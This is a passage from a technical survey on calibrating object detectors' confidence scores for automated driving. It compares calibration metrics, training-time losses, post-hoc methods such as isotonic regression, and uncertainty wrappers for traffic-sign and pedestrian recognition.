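With all five variables, the simple versions did best. Independent beta calibration lowered the error from 10.2% to 3.6%, and independent logistic calibration lowered it to 3.8%. Histogram binning lowered it to 5.3% and dependent beta calibration to 6.3%. The two halves of the data held 500 images in total, too few to fit a complicated correction well. In *Confidence Calibration for Object Detection and Segmentation*, Küppers, Haselhoff and colleagues (2022) also found that histogram binning did poorly for classes with few examples. For a team with a few hundred labelled street images, the six-number logistic calibrator seems the sensible first choice.

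### Calibration that changes the ranking

Logistic and beta calibration on the score alone keep detections in the same order. Histogram binning does not, because it gives all detections in a bin the same score and may give a higher bin a lower score. Isotonic regression prevents such reversals. In the Cityscapes test, histogram binning lowered the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.952 to 0.902. At the stricter IoU threshold of 0.75, the drop was larger, from 0.896 to 0.757.

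Calibrators that use box size also change the order of detections, but this can be an improvement. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (Gilg, Teepe and colleagues, 2021) proves that expected average precision is highest when detections are sorted by their true probability of being correct. A detector does not achieve this order if it gives the same score to large boxes with a precision of 0.9 and small boxes with a precision of 0.7.

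Their first correction split the CenterNet detector's detections into three size groups and applied histogram binning to each, but this lowered mean average precision on COCO from 40.1 to 35.7. They then interpolated linearly between bins, which preserved the order of detections within each size group, and gave every bin the same number of detections. With these and a few smaller changes, mean average precision rose to 40.4. Two-stage detectors, which propose regions before classifying them, gained almost nothing.

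Adding box size to a calibrator can be unsafe even if it raises average precision. If the operating threshold in the example is 0.75, all 200 boxes pass before calibration. Afterwards the small boxes score 0.7 and the software discards them. Precision rises from 0.8 to 0.9, but 70 correct detections become misses, and many of those are distant pedestrians. Engineers therefore have to choose the threshold again after adding size.

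### Objections to D-ECE

The measured error depends on where the bins begin and end. Suppose 100 boxes score 0.72 and 82 of them are right, while another 100 score 0.78 and 68 are right. A bin from 0.70 to 0.80 has an average score of 0.75 and a precision of 0.75, so the error is zero. Splitting this bin at 0.75 raises the error to 0.10.

Narrower bins reveal more but need more data. Dividing each of the five variables into five intervals makes 3,125 bins, and putting eight detections in each would take 25,000 detections even if they were spread evenly. Real detections cluster, so many bins fall below the minimum and are left out of the calculation. Those bins hold the unusual combinations of position and size, which a safety engineer may care about most. Because they had only 100 images, Campi, Tondo and colleagues (2026) grouped detections by score alone in *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations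 to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging*.

The matching rule is also stricter on small boxes. In *Correctness Metric Matters*, Zhang and Su (2026) calculated that a box placed two pixels off horizontally and one pixel off vertically has an IoU of 0.87 if the object measures 32 by 96 pixels, but only 0.30 if it measures 4 by 12, so the smaller detection counts as wrong. In thermal images taken from drones, they judged 84% of the detections with an IoU below 0.5 to be correct by a distance-based measure, after excluding cases where another object was a possible match. Some of the 30 small boxes counted as wrong in the example may also lie on real pedestrians. Lowering their scores would then make the car less likely to react to people the detector has found.

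D-ECE also ignores missed objects. Küppers and colleagues acknowledged this in 2020, but they calibrated to precision because they saw no way to calibrate to recall from a detector's output alone. In *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection*, Conde, Lopes and Premebida (2023) proposed a measure that counts every miss as a false detection with a score of 1. Suppose the top bin holds 100 detections with an average score of 0.95, and 95 are right. That bin adds nothing to the D-ECE. If the detector also misses 50 objects, the new measure replaces the precision of 0.95 with 95/150, or 0.63, which creates a gap of 0.32.

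Misses affect only the top bin of this measure, so they aren't counted if no detection scores high enough to enter that bin. Another of their measures adds a full point for each miss, a penalty that recalibrating the detections can't reduce.

Ideally, a planner would also have a probability that a stretch of road is empty, which detectors don't provide. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) tried to derive one from the scores of two detectors. Platt scaling fitted to regions of one size cut the calibration error from 0.99 to 0.002, but the error on regions of other sizes was about as large as before.

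### Replacing bins with a smooth estimate

Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko (2023), in *Beyond Classification*, answered the objection about bins with an estimator based on density. For each detection v, it estimates precision at the score s_v from all the other detections, and gives more weight to those with similar scores:

CE = (1/w) Σᵥ | Σᵤ k(s_v, s_u) z_u / Σᵤ k(s_v, s_u) − s_v |

Here w is the number of detections, and u runs over all of them except v. The value z_u is 1 if detection u is right and 0 if it is wrong. It can instead be the IoU, to account for how well the box fits. The kernel k shrinks as two scores move apart. The estimate uses no bin edges and converges to the true error as the data grow.

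In practice the gain was small. On artificial data with a known error, the estimator and D-ECE with 20 bins performed about equally well, and both were accurate with a few thousand detections. The researchers set the kernel's width automatically from the data, but a kernel that is too wide blends the boxes at 0.72 with those at 0.78, just as a wide bin does. The sum still leaves out missed objects, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of detections, so 10,000 detections require about 100 million comparisons.

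The estimator compares detections by score alone, so the team applied it separately to small, medium and large objects. On Pascal VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs, Faster R-CNN's error was 48% for small objects and 31% for large ones, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. On COCO, the error was lower for small objects (36%) than for large ones (41%). A size correction fitted on one dataset could therefore make the scores worse on another.

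## Calibration during training compared with calibration afterwards

Post-hoc calibration requires labelled images that resemble those the detector will process in use, and developers may have none to spare. Training-time calibration is meant to avoid this need by adding a term to the loss (the number that training minimises), so that the detector learns better-calibrated scores from its ordinary training images. Researchers proposed several such losses in 2022 and 2023, and in their tests these mostly did better than temperature scaling. In 2024 Kuzucu and colleagues, at the British company Five AI, repeated the comparison with more carefully prepared post-hoc calibrators, which did much better than the training-time losses.

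### A loss that ties confidence to precision

In *Bridging Precision and Confidence*, Munir, Khan and colleagues (2023) argued that ordinary training does not directly reward a detector for scoring correct boxes high and incorrect boxes low. Their loss sorts the detections from each small batch of training images into four groups, according to whether each detection is correct and whether it is confident, meaning that it scores 0.5 or more.

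| | Confident | Not confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right | A | B |
| Wrong | C | D |

The aim is to maximize the share (A + D) / (A + B + C + D), which is not quite the same as calibration. If 100 boxes score 0.7 and 70 of them are right, the scores are perfectly calibrated, but 30 boxes still fall into group C.

Training works through many small adjustments, and counts don't respond to those. Raising a score from 0.30 to 0.31, for example, changes none of the four counts. The team therefore replaced each count with a sum over the scores s in that group:

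A = Σ s · tanh(s)

B = Σ s · (1 − tanh(s))

C = Σ (1 − s) · tanh(s)

D = Σ (1 − s) · (1 − tanh(s))

The function tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, rises from 0 to 0.76 as s goes from 0 to 1. The loss is

L = ln(1 + (B + C) / (A + D)),

and the team added it to the detector's usual losses for classes and boxes. Like D-ECE, the loss ignores missed objects.

Suppose a batch contains two correct boxes, scored 0.9 and 0.3, and two wrong boxes, scored 0.8 and 0.2. Then A and D are both 0.64, B is 0.21, C is 0.13 and the loss is 0.24. If the detector raised the score of the second correct box from 0.3 to 0.6, that box would move from group B to group A and the loss would fall to 0.08, as intended.

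Smaller steps can have the opposite effect. Raising the right box from 0.3 to only 0.4 increases the loss to 0.26, and raising the wrong box from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers it to 0.20. Under the published formula, the loss within each group falls as scores move further from 0.5, whether or not the box is right. The usual classification loss still pulls scores in the correct direction, so the combined training can work, but the added term does not consistently push scores towards calibration.

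The team tested the loss on Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector. The loss lowered D-ECE from 12.8% to 10.3% on COCO photographs, from 13.8% to 9.9% on Cityscapes street images, and from 19.5% to 12.5% on street images with simulated fog. Average precision barely changed. Temperature scaling raised the COCO error to 14.2%, which seemed to show that a simple correction after training was not enough for detectors.

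### Cal-DETR and other training-time methods

In 2022, Munir and three co-authors published a loss called TCD, which uses the overlap between detections and real objects as part of its target. In 2023, Pathiraja, Gunawardhana and Khan published a method that jointly calibrates the scores of all classes and the position of the box.

A detection transformer refines its boxes and scores through a series of layers, often six. Cal-DETR, also from Munir's group in 2023, treats large differences between the layers' outputs as a sign of uncertainty and uses them to adjust the logits during training. It had the lowest COCO error of the training-time methods that Kuzucu and colleagues compared.

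Popordanoska and colleagues also used their density-based estimate of calibration error as a training loss. They found that fine-tuning an already trained detector with this loss for a few epochs (passes through the training data) reduced the error. Fine-tuning takes much less computation than training from scratch, but it still requires the detector's weights and training software, which a carmaker that buys a finished detector may not have.

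### Scores that should match the overlap

With a required IoU of 0.5, D-ECE treats a box with an IoU of 0.51 as fully right and one with an IoU of 0.49 as fully wrong. Kuzucu and colleagues objected that this throws away useful information about how well a box fits. They gave the example of two detected cars with IoUs of 0.74 and 0.48. A calibrator fitted for D-ECE is trained with targets of 1 and 0 for these boxes, although both lie on real cars.

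The localisation-aware expected calibration error (LaECE), from 2023 work on self-aware detection, takes account of the fit:

LaECE = (1/K) Σ_c Σ_j (|D_cj| / |D_c|) · |conf(c, j) − prec(c, j) · IoU(c, j)|

Here K is the number of classes, D_c is the set of detections of class c, and D_cj is the subset of D_c in score bin j. The last three terms are the bin's average score, its precision and the average IoU of its correct detections. The measure uses 25 bins and gives every class equal weight, so that common classes don't dominate. In the example, the targets become 0.74 and 0.

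LaECE₀, the measure that Kuzucu and colleagues proposed, lowers the required IoU to zero:

LaECE₀ = (1/K) Σ_c Σ_j (|D_cj| / |D_c|) · |conf(c, j) − IoU(c, j)|

The average IoU now covers all detections in the bin, and any that match no object count as zero. The two cars get targets of 0.74 and 0.48.

Errors within a bin can still cancel out. The team's stricter measure, LaACE₀, therefore compares each score s_i with the IoU of its own box:

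LaACE₀ = (1/K) Σ_c (1/|D_c|) Σ_i |s_i − IoU_i|

This second measure, LaACE₀, can reward scores that are too low. Suppose ten detections get the same score. Seven match nothing and three have an IoU of 0.8, so the average IoU is 0.24. A score of 0.24 gives an LaECE₀ of zero and an LaACE₀ of 0.34. A score of zero would be badly calibrated, yet it lowers LaACE₀ to 0.24, because the median minimises the average absolute error and the median IoU here is zero.

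A more basic objection to using IoU as the target is that it also combines whether an object exists with how well the box fits it. A score of 0.5 could belong to boxes that always lie on a real car but have an IoU of 0.5 with it, or to boxes that fit perfectly half the time and otherwise mark empty road. A planner should brake in the first case because a car is always there. For that decision, the probability that the object exists is more useful than the expected overlap.

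None of these calibration errors counts missed objects, so the team paired them with an accuracy measure that does, the localisation-recall-precision error (LRP):

LRP = (N_FP + N_FN + Σ E_loc) / (N_FP + N_FN + N_TP)

N_FP, N_FN and N_TP are the numbers of false alarms, misses and correct detections. The sum runs over the correct detections, and E_loc is (1 − IoU) / (1 − τ), where τ is the required IoU. An LRP of zero means the detector found every object with a perfect box and raised no false alarms.

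Unlike average precision, LRP can help choose an operating threshold. In the earlier example with four pedestrians and eight boxes, suppose every correct box has an IoU of 0.8 and τ is zero. At thresholds of 0.85, 0.50 and 0.10, LRP is 0.60, 0.52 and 0.60, so the middle threshold is best, whereas average precision was highest at the lowest threshold. However, LRP weights misses and false alarms equally, a weakness it shares with the F1 score.

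### Two thresholds and two calibrators

Deformable DETR returns hundreds of boxes for every image, most with very low scores. Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024) explained in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* that this happens because training rewards this type of detector for producing one well-calibrated box per object and pushing the scores of all duplicates towards zero, even when the duplicates fit the object well. If a calibrator were fitted to every box, the fit would depend mostly on boxes that no system would use.

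Kuzucu and colleagues therefore used two thresholds for each class:

1. On the calibration set, find the threshold on raw scores that gives the lowest LRP when any overlap counts as a match, and discard the boxes below it.
2. Fit a calibrator to the remaining boxes, with the IoU of each box as the target.
3. Correct the scores and choose an operating threshold on the corrected scores, again by the lowest LRP.

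In use, the software drops boxes that score below the first threshold, calibrates the remaining scores, and then drops boxes below the second threshold. The second threshold is necessary because calibration changes what a given score means.

The team offered two calibrators. Platt scaling again corrects the logit z with a straight line, wz + c. To fit w and c, it minimises the sum over all boxes of

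−[IoU · ln q + (1 − IoU) · ln(1 − q)],

where q is the corrected score. For each box, this is smallest when q equals its IoU.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw score should never get a lower corrected score. Among all step functions that satisfy this rule, it picks the one with the smallest squared error. *Probability Calibration Trees* (2018) names the standard algorithm, pair-adjacent violators. The algorithm goes through the boxes from the lowest score to the highest and, whenever a target is lower than the previous one, merges the two and assigns their average to both. If that average is lower than the step before, it merges again. Unlike histogram binning, which needs intervals fixed in advance, isotonic regression finds their number and boundaries from the data.

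The following invented example fits three calibrators to six boxes.

| Raw score | IoU | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Average gap from IoU | 0.17 (raw) | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

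The IoU falls from 0.50 to 0.30 between the second and third boxes, so isotonic regression gives both boxes 0.40. It merges the fourth and fifth boxes in the same way. Its small gap overstates how well it works, because the gap is measured on the same boxes it was fitted to. With so few examples, it would probably do worse on new ones.

The best temperature for temperature scaling is 1.62, which pulls every score towards 0.5. This corrects the top box's score but raises the false alarm's score from 0.40 to 0.44. Temperature scaling cannot move a score across 0.5, but Platt scaling can because it also adds a bias term c to every logit. With w = 1.19 and c = −0.94, Platt scaling lowers the false alarm's score to 0.19.

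### Why the COCO result reversed

Earlier comparisons had tested detectors on COCO but fitted the post-hoc calibrator on Objects365, another collection of everyday photographs. Kuzucu and colleagues instead split COCO's 5,000 validation images in half, fitted isotonic regression on one half and tested it on the other. They used precision as the target and kept the usual score threshold of 0.30.

| Method | Calibration set | D-ECE (%) | Average precision |
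|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR, uncalibrated | None | 12.8 | 44.1 |
| Cal-DETR | None | 8.7 | 44.4 |
| Isotonic regression | Objects365 | 14.2 | 44.1 |
| Isotonic regression | COCO | 1.3 | 44.1 |

Changing only the images used to fit the calibrator took it from worse than no calibration to far better than Cal-DETR. Isotonic regression did receive 2,500 labelled images that Cal-DETR did not, which could be considered an unfair advantage. However, that is only about 2% of the size of the 118,000-image training set, and a development team needs some labelled images outside the training set to choose an operating threshold, whichever method it uses.

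The mismatched data also reduced accuracy. When both the calibrator and the thresholds came from Objects365, temperature scaling raised the LRP error of Deformable DETR on COCO from 57.3% to 61.5%, because the score thresholds that worked best on Objects365 were wrong for COCO.

Another problem was that researchers had usually calculated D-ECE from detections that scored above 0.30, whatever the detector. Cal-DETR had the lowest error only at that threshold. At the others, temperature scaling did better, even though the team had fitted it on Objects365. Among five uncalibrated detectors, RS R-CNN had the highest error at a threshold of 0.30 and the lowest at 0.70. The advantage of isotonic regression did not depend on the fixed threshold. With thresholds chosen by LRP, its error was 2.6%, compared with 9.7% for Cal-DETR.

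On Cityscapes, the earlier baselines were also undertrained. Researchers had trained Deformable DETR for 50 epochs, the usual number for COCO, although Cityscapes has about a fortieth as many images. Kuzucu and colleagues trained it four times as long and on larger images. Its D-ECE fell from 13.8% to 2.9% without any calibration method, and its average precision rose from 26.8 to 36.1. Cal-DETR's D-ECE fell too, from 8.4% to 4.0%, but was now higher than Deformable DETR's.

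This result undercuts the improvement Munir and colleagues reported on Cityscapes, because their baseline had the same 13.8% error and average precision of 26.8. With the longer training, their loss gave a D-ECE of 8.3% on half of the validation images, compared with 3.2% for the ordinary detector. It also lowered average precision from 37.3 to 30.7.

Finally, the only post-hoc baseline in earlier studies was temperature scaling, which has no bias term. On COCO, adding a bias term to a calibrator that already had matching data and a suitable threshold cut D-ECE from 10.0% to 2.4%. On Cityscapes, it cut D-ECE only from 3.6% to 3.2%. On Sim10k, a set of synthetic driving images, Munir and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on matching data, and it still raised the error from 10.3% to 15.7%. The missing bias term may help to explain this increase, which mismatched data cannot.

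### Street scenes, fog and a counterexample

The next comparison used LaECE₀, with IoU as the calibration target. Kuzucu and colleagues fitted the calibrators on 250 ordinary Cityscapes images or 2,500 COCO images, then tested them on images of the same kind and on altered or unfamiliar ones. All values are percentages.

| Method | Cityscapes | Foggy Cityscapes | COCO | Corrupted COCO | Obj45K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
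| Uncalibrated | 20.3 | 18.5 | 12.7 | 14.6 | 16.4 |
| TCD (2022) | 16.8 | 24.4 | 13.0 | 14.6 | 16.3 |
| Munir and colleagues' loss (2023) | 23.8 | 24.7 | 12.4 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Cal-DETR (2023) | 21.3 | 20.0 | 11.6 | 13.8 | 18.8 |
| Platt scaling | 9.6 | 11.3 | 9.6 | 12.8 | 17.0 |
| Isotonic regression | 9.0 | 10.0 | 7.7 | 10.7 | 17.2 |

On Cityscapes, Cal-DETR was slightly worse than no calibration, while isotonic regression more than halved the calibration error. Isotonic regression did nearly as well in fog, although it was fitted without foggy images. The fog test used Foggy Cityscapes, which adds simulated fog to the same street images, with visibility of 600, 300 or 150 metres. Because the cameras, streets and labels are unchanged, this is an easier test than real fog, which can also bring wet lenses and different traffic.

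Calibrating the detector's confidence scores with isotonic regression did not improve detection in fog. The detector's LRP error was 57.2% on ordinary images and 69.4% on foggy ones before calibration, and 69.5% on foggy ones afterwards.

Obj45K is a more natural test of distribution shift. It contains 45,000 photographs from Objects365 with the same 80 classes as COCO. Isotonic regression fitted on COCO raised LaECE₀ on this dataset from 16.4% to 17.2%. This is the same mismatch that undermined the earlier comparisons, in the opposite direction. LaACE₀ improved from 35.8% to 33.3%, but low scores can improve that measure, so the drop is weak evidence of better calibration.

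However, the counterexample doesn't favour training-time calibration. On the unfamiliar images of Obj45K, Cal-DETR had the highest error, and the best of the three training-time methods improved on the uncalibrated detector by only 0.1 points.

The choice of target also matters on familiar images. On Cityscapes, isotonic regression fitted to a localisation-aware target raised D-ECE from 3.2% to 14.2%. Fitting it to precision instead lowered D-ECE to 1.5%, but reduced LaECE only from 20.8% to 19.6%. The uncalibrated detector's confidence was already a good estimate of whether a box was right, and the IoU-based correction largely removed that property. Engineers therefore have to decide before fitting a calibrator whether the planner needs confidence to reflect only the chance that a box is right, or also how accurately the box is placed.

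The advantage of post-hoc calibration held across detectors. Isotonic regression lowered LaECE₀ on COCO from 10.6–34.4% to 6.7–8.9% across 14 detectors, with almost no change in accuracy. Rare classes remained difficult because a calibrator for each class needs enough labelled examples to fit. On LVIS, which has about a thousand classes, some with very few labelled examples, the error fell from roughly 25% to 17%.

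### Has the conclusion held?

*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) supports the conclusion for cases where the calibration data match the data in use. The paper compares both approaches on nuScenes, a driving dataset with cameras and laser scanners, using detectors that return three-dimensional boxes. It averages the error over thresholds from 0.05 to 0.60 so that the result does not depend on a single threshold. It also tests calibrators on data with ten kinds of simulated sensor corruption, each at three levels of severity. The table gives D-ECE in per cent.

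| Method | Camera | Laser | Camera, corrupted | Laser, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 8.6 | 15.5 | 13.0 | 22.5 |
| Cal-DETR, adapted | 9.3 | 15.5 | | |
| TCD, adapted | 9.6 | 18.2 | | |
| Isotonic, all classes together | 7.5 | 9.9 | 12.0 | 15.7 |
| Isotonic, each class separately | 3.0 | 1.9 | 7.4 | 7.1 |
| Isotonic with feature density, each class separately | 3.0 | 1.8 | 7.2 | 6.9 |

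The training-time methods were designed for flat images and the team had to adapt them, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. The team noted that TCD relies on IoU, which drops sharply for small objects in three dimensions. But the gap is large, and it agrees with the 2024 result, which used different sensors and a different matching rule. Most of the gain on the camera detector comes from using a separate calibrator for each class, probably because nuScenes has many cars and few examples of some other classes.

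Corruption more than doubled the error after class-by-class isotonic regression, although it remained well below the uncalibrated error. The team's own method tries to recover some of this loss during operation. It estimates how closely the internal features behind each detection resemble those of correct detections in the training data, and combines this estimate, called feature density, with the score before applying isotonic regression. Two detections with the same raw score can therefore get different corrections if their feature densities differ.

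Under simulated corruption this helped only slightly. The gain was larger when the team trained and calibrated the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore. Isotonic regression lowered the error there from 10.1% to 5.1%, and adding feature density lowered it to 3.6%. Post-hoc calibration can therefore still help after a real change of location, although the Obj45K result might suggest otherwise. The density estimate took 9 milliseconds on a data-centre processor, and a simpler version took 0.6 milliseconds with nearly the same accuracy.

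The best argument for changing the training is that a later correction based only on the score can't separate good and bad boxes that share a score. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes*, found an error of this kind in infrared detectors that use the temperature contrast between people and their surroundings. Calibration error was about 14% when the contrasts kept their true scale and were matched to the right people, and about 5% when the team removed either property. Temperature scaling largely removed the part of the error due to scale, but not the part due to how people were paired with their backgrounds. The experiment doesn't overturn the 2024 result, which relied on stronger calibrators than temperature scaling.

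Zhang and Su tried to improve the training target for tiny people in infrared drone images. Their loss, the average absolute gap between each score and its target, was simpler than that of Munir and colleagues. With IoU as the target, it gave worse calibration than ordinary training. In the images with the lowest contrast, the average gap between score and IoU rose from 6.9% to 7.6%. Replacing IoU with a distance-based target reduced the gap to 7.1%, still above the 6.9% from ordinary training. When calibration was measured against the distance-based target, training with that target gave slightly better calibration than ordinary training in two of three contrast groups.

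Isotonic regression lowered the 7.1% further, to 6.4%, so the two approaches can work together. But Zhang and Su did not compare this combination with isotonic regression on an ordinarily trained detector, so their results don't show whether the new loss was worth adding. *Calibration in One Go* (2026) combines the approaches more closely by making the fitting of a post-hoc calibrator part of training. It does this for classifiers, and extending it to detectors would also require matching boxes and choosing thresholds.

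Both approaches have trouble when conditions change. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors that move between datasets, concludes that calibration often breaks down after such a move and is difficult to restore without labels from the new conditions. Zhang and Su see it as a drawback of isotonic regression that engineers must refit it whenever the sensor, altitude or type of scene changes. A detector calibrated through its training loss is also affected, because the loss shaped its scores on data from the old conditions. Correcting this would mean labelling new images and retraining the detector, whereas refitting isotonic regression needs only the labels and a quick calculation.

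## Traffic sign recognition with error bounds for each driving condition

The uncertainty wrapper, a method from the German software research institute Fraunhofer IESE, estimates a model's error rate separately for each set of driving conditions. Isotonic regression on scores alone, by contrast, applies the same correction in sunshine and in rain. The wrapper leaves the model unchanged and doesn't need its confidence scores. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) introduced the method with traffic sign recognition as its example.

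The model in this example receives an image that already shows one sign and names its type, such as a stop sign or a 50 km/h limit. It does not locate signs, so an error is a wrong name rather than a missing or badly placed box. The institute later applied the wrapper to a pedestrian detector, where box errors are also possible.

### Three sources of error

Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI*, separates three reasons why a model's output may be wrong:

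- Model fit: the model makes some errors even on good images of the kind it was built for.
- Input quality: rain, darkness, blur or low resolution cause additional errors.
- Scope compliance: the model may be running outside its intended scope, or ODD.

A model tested on German signs is outside its scope on American roads. It can also end up outside its scope in Germany as signs change. In 2017 alone, Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 signs.

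Kläs also explains why the estimate should come from outside the model. Knowing that an image has low resolution helps to predict whether the model's answer is wrong, but training tends to discard that information because it does not help the model recognise the sign. A separate component can keep it, and can also use data from a rain sensor or GPS.

### From sensor readings to an error rate

The wrapper works in four steps:

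1. Sensors, or small image models, measure conditions that the developers have listed, such as rain, darkness and blur.
2. A decision tree uses these measurements to sort the image into a group.
3. The wrapper looks up an upper confidence bound on the model's error rate in that group.
4. A separate check estimates the probability that the car is outside the intended scope, and the wrapper combines this with the bound.

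Developers build the tree from images for which they know whether the model was right. At each branch, an algorithm picks the question that best separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the model makes 500 errors on 10,000 images, and 400 of them are on the 2,000 rainy images. Asking about rain splits the overall error rate of 5% into 20% for rainy images and 1.25% for the rest. The developers then recalculate each group's error rate on a separate calibration set. The method resembles histogram binning, except that the groups come from the driving conditions and each gets an upper bound instead of an average.

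If b is the group's bound and p the probability of being outside the scope, the combined estimate is

u = b(1 − p) + p.

This formula assumes that the model always fails outside its scope. Kläs and Jöckel illustrate the result in *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components* with three invented cases in which the model reports a 50 km/h limit. The error bound is 100% when the GPS coordinates are in New York. In Germany, it is 0.2% on a dry day and 1.7% in rain of 7 mm per hour.

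### How many images a bound needs

A group with no errors in its calibration images does not have an error rate of zero. The upper bound is the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result. For k errors among n images and 95% confidence, it is the rate p that solves

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from n. The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer. With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

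| Images in group | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound, 95% confidence | Upper bound, 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| 50 | 0 | 0% | 5.8% | 12.9% |
| 50 | 3 | 6% | 14.8% | 23.6% |

A model that makes no errors in freezing fog would still get an error bound of 5.8% if the developers had only 50 images of those conditions. They can merge small groups of images to lower the bound, but the merged group may mix easy conditions with hard ones.

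Confidence of 95% is also rather low for a tree with many groups. A tree with eight levels of questions can have 256 groups, and about 13 of their bounds could be too low by chance. At 99.9% confidence, the expected number falls to 0.3, but higher confidence needs more data. The dry-day bound of 0.2% in the illustration is at 99.99% confidence, which takes about 4,600 images without an error.

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, used such bounds to check a safety target for stop signs. Their component may overlook a stop sign without warning in at most 0.2% of cases, again at 99.99% confidence. On 100,000 test images, it must therefore miss fewer than 149 signs, although 0.2% of the images would be 200. The requirement changes as other evidence comes in:

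| Evidence, added row by row | Highest acceptable bound from testing | If 0.1% of test labels may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only, car never leaves scope | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Car is outside scope 0.05% of the time | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| A monitor flags 85 of 200 misses | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| GPS reveals most trips outside Germany | 0.25% | 0.15% |

The monitor flagged 42.5% of the misses, but the calculation uses only 30%, the lower confidence bound. Wrong labels have the largest effect, because a wrong label could hide a miss. With testing alone, wrong labels reduce the limit from 149 misses to 64. Based on these invented numbers, a team might gain more from checking its labels than from adding a monitor.

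### Ten frames of the same sign

A car photographs each sign many times as it approaches. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) extends the wrapper to use these successive frames. Groß and colleagues took 1,307 image series from a public collection of German signs. The collection has no weather records, so they added nine defects by computer: rain, darkness, haze, natural and artificial backlight, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens, a steamed-up lens and motion blur. They used historical weather data and street locations to combine these defects realistically.

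The team used 522 series for training, 392 for calibration and 392 for testing, and cut the calibration and test series to ten frames. After each frame, the system chooses the class with the most votes so far, and the latest vote breaks a tie. The model misclassified 7.89% of single frames. Voting lowered the error rate to 5.57% on average and to 3.69% at the tenth frame, though part of the improvement in later frames comes from the sign getting larger in the image.

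The vote after ten frames was wrong in about one series in 27. If each frame had an independent 7.89% chance of error, the vote would be wrong in less than one series in 1,000, since at least five frames would have to be wrong. Like a detector's misses, these errors cluster, because a dirty lens stays dirty for the whole approach. In this test, all the defects except motion blur and artificial backlight stayed fixed throughout a series.

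Multiplying the uncertainties of successive frames therefore gives a combined uncertainty that is far too low. Groß and colleagues compared this with other ways of combining them, using the same voting method throughout. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimated probability of an error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 otherwise). Overconfidence is the part of the score due to estimates that were too low, and lower values are better for both measures.

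| Estimate after each frame | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Latest frame's uncertainty | 0.0498 | 0.00004 |
| Product of all frames' uncertainties | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Lowest uncertainty so far | 0.0481 | 0.0002 |
| Highest uncertainty so far | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Time-series wrapper | 0.0356 | 0 |

The product has a better Brier score than the latest frame's estimate but is over 100 times as overconfident, so the Brier score alone is a poor guide for a safety function.

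The time-series wrapper gives the decision tree four additional inputs: the share of frames that agree with the vote, the number of frames so far, the number of different classes proposed, and the summed certainty of the agreeing frames. The tree then learns from the data how reliable a run of agreeing frames is, so the wrapper doesn't have to assume that frames are independent. Using only the share of agreeing frames and the summed certainty worked as well as using all four inputs.

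At 99.9% confidence, the best group had an error bound of 0.72% and covered 65.9% of the test cases. The best bound from the original wrapper was more than twice as high and applied to about half as many cases.

Dependence between frames also affects the bounds, because the binomial formula treats every calibration image as an independent trial. The calibration set held about 110,000 images, but they came from 392 recorded series, each altered in 28 ways. Suppose a group of 1,000 images shows 100 signs in ten frames each, and the model classifies either all ten frames of a sign correctly or all ten incorrectly. The effective sample size is then 100, and with no errors the 95% bound is about 3% instead of 0.3%. Overconfidence was zero on the test signs, which suggests that the high confidence level left enough margin here. A team that needs a defensible bound should still use the number of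 signs as the sample size rather than the number of frames.

### A pedestrian detector and abrupt jumps

*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) applies the wrapper to the object detector YOLOv3 in the driving simulator CARLA. It uses an operating threshold of 0.5 and a lenient matching criterion, counting a pedestrian as found if a box reached an IoU of 0.25. Without tuning for the task, the detector missed about 28% of pedestrians within 25 metres.

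Their decision tree used the weather and each pedestrian's distance and visibility. In a simplified version, the error estimate was 13% for pedestrians up to 15.5 metres away and 46% for those farther away. Further splits produced groups with error estimates from 5% to 93%. The condition-based monitors that Salvi and colleagues tested gave almost no safety gain, but they used only properties of the whole image, whereas distance and visibility can differ between pedestrians in the same frame.

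The data contained an entry for every actual pedestrian, so these estimates include misses, which D-ECE leaves out. The simulator supplied the distance even when the detector missed the pedestrian, but on the road, a missed pedestrian has no box from which to calculate a distance. The wrapper could not tell the planner that a missed pedestrian is there, but it could still give the miss rate for any pedestrian who might be 20 metres ahead in the rain, and the car could slow down accordingly.

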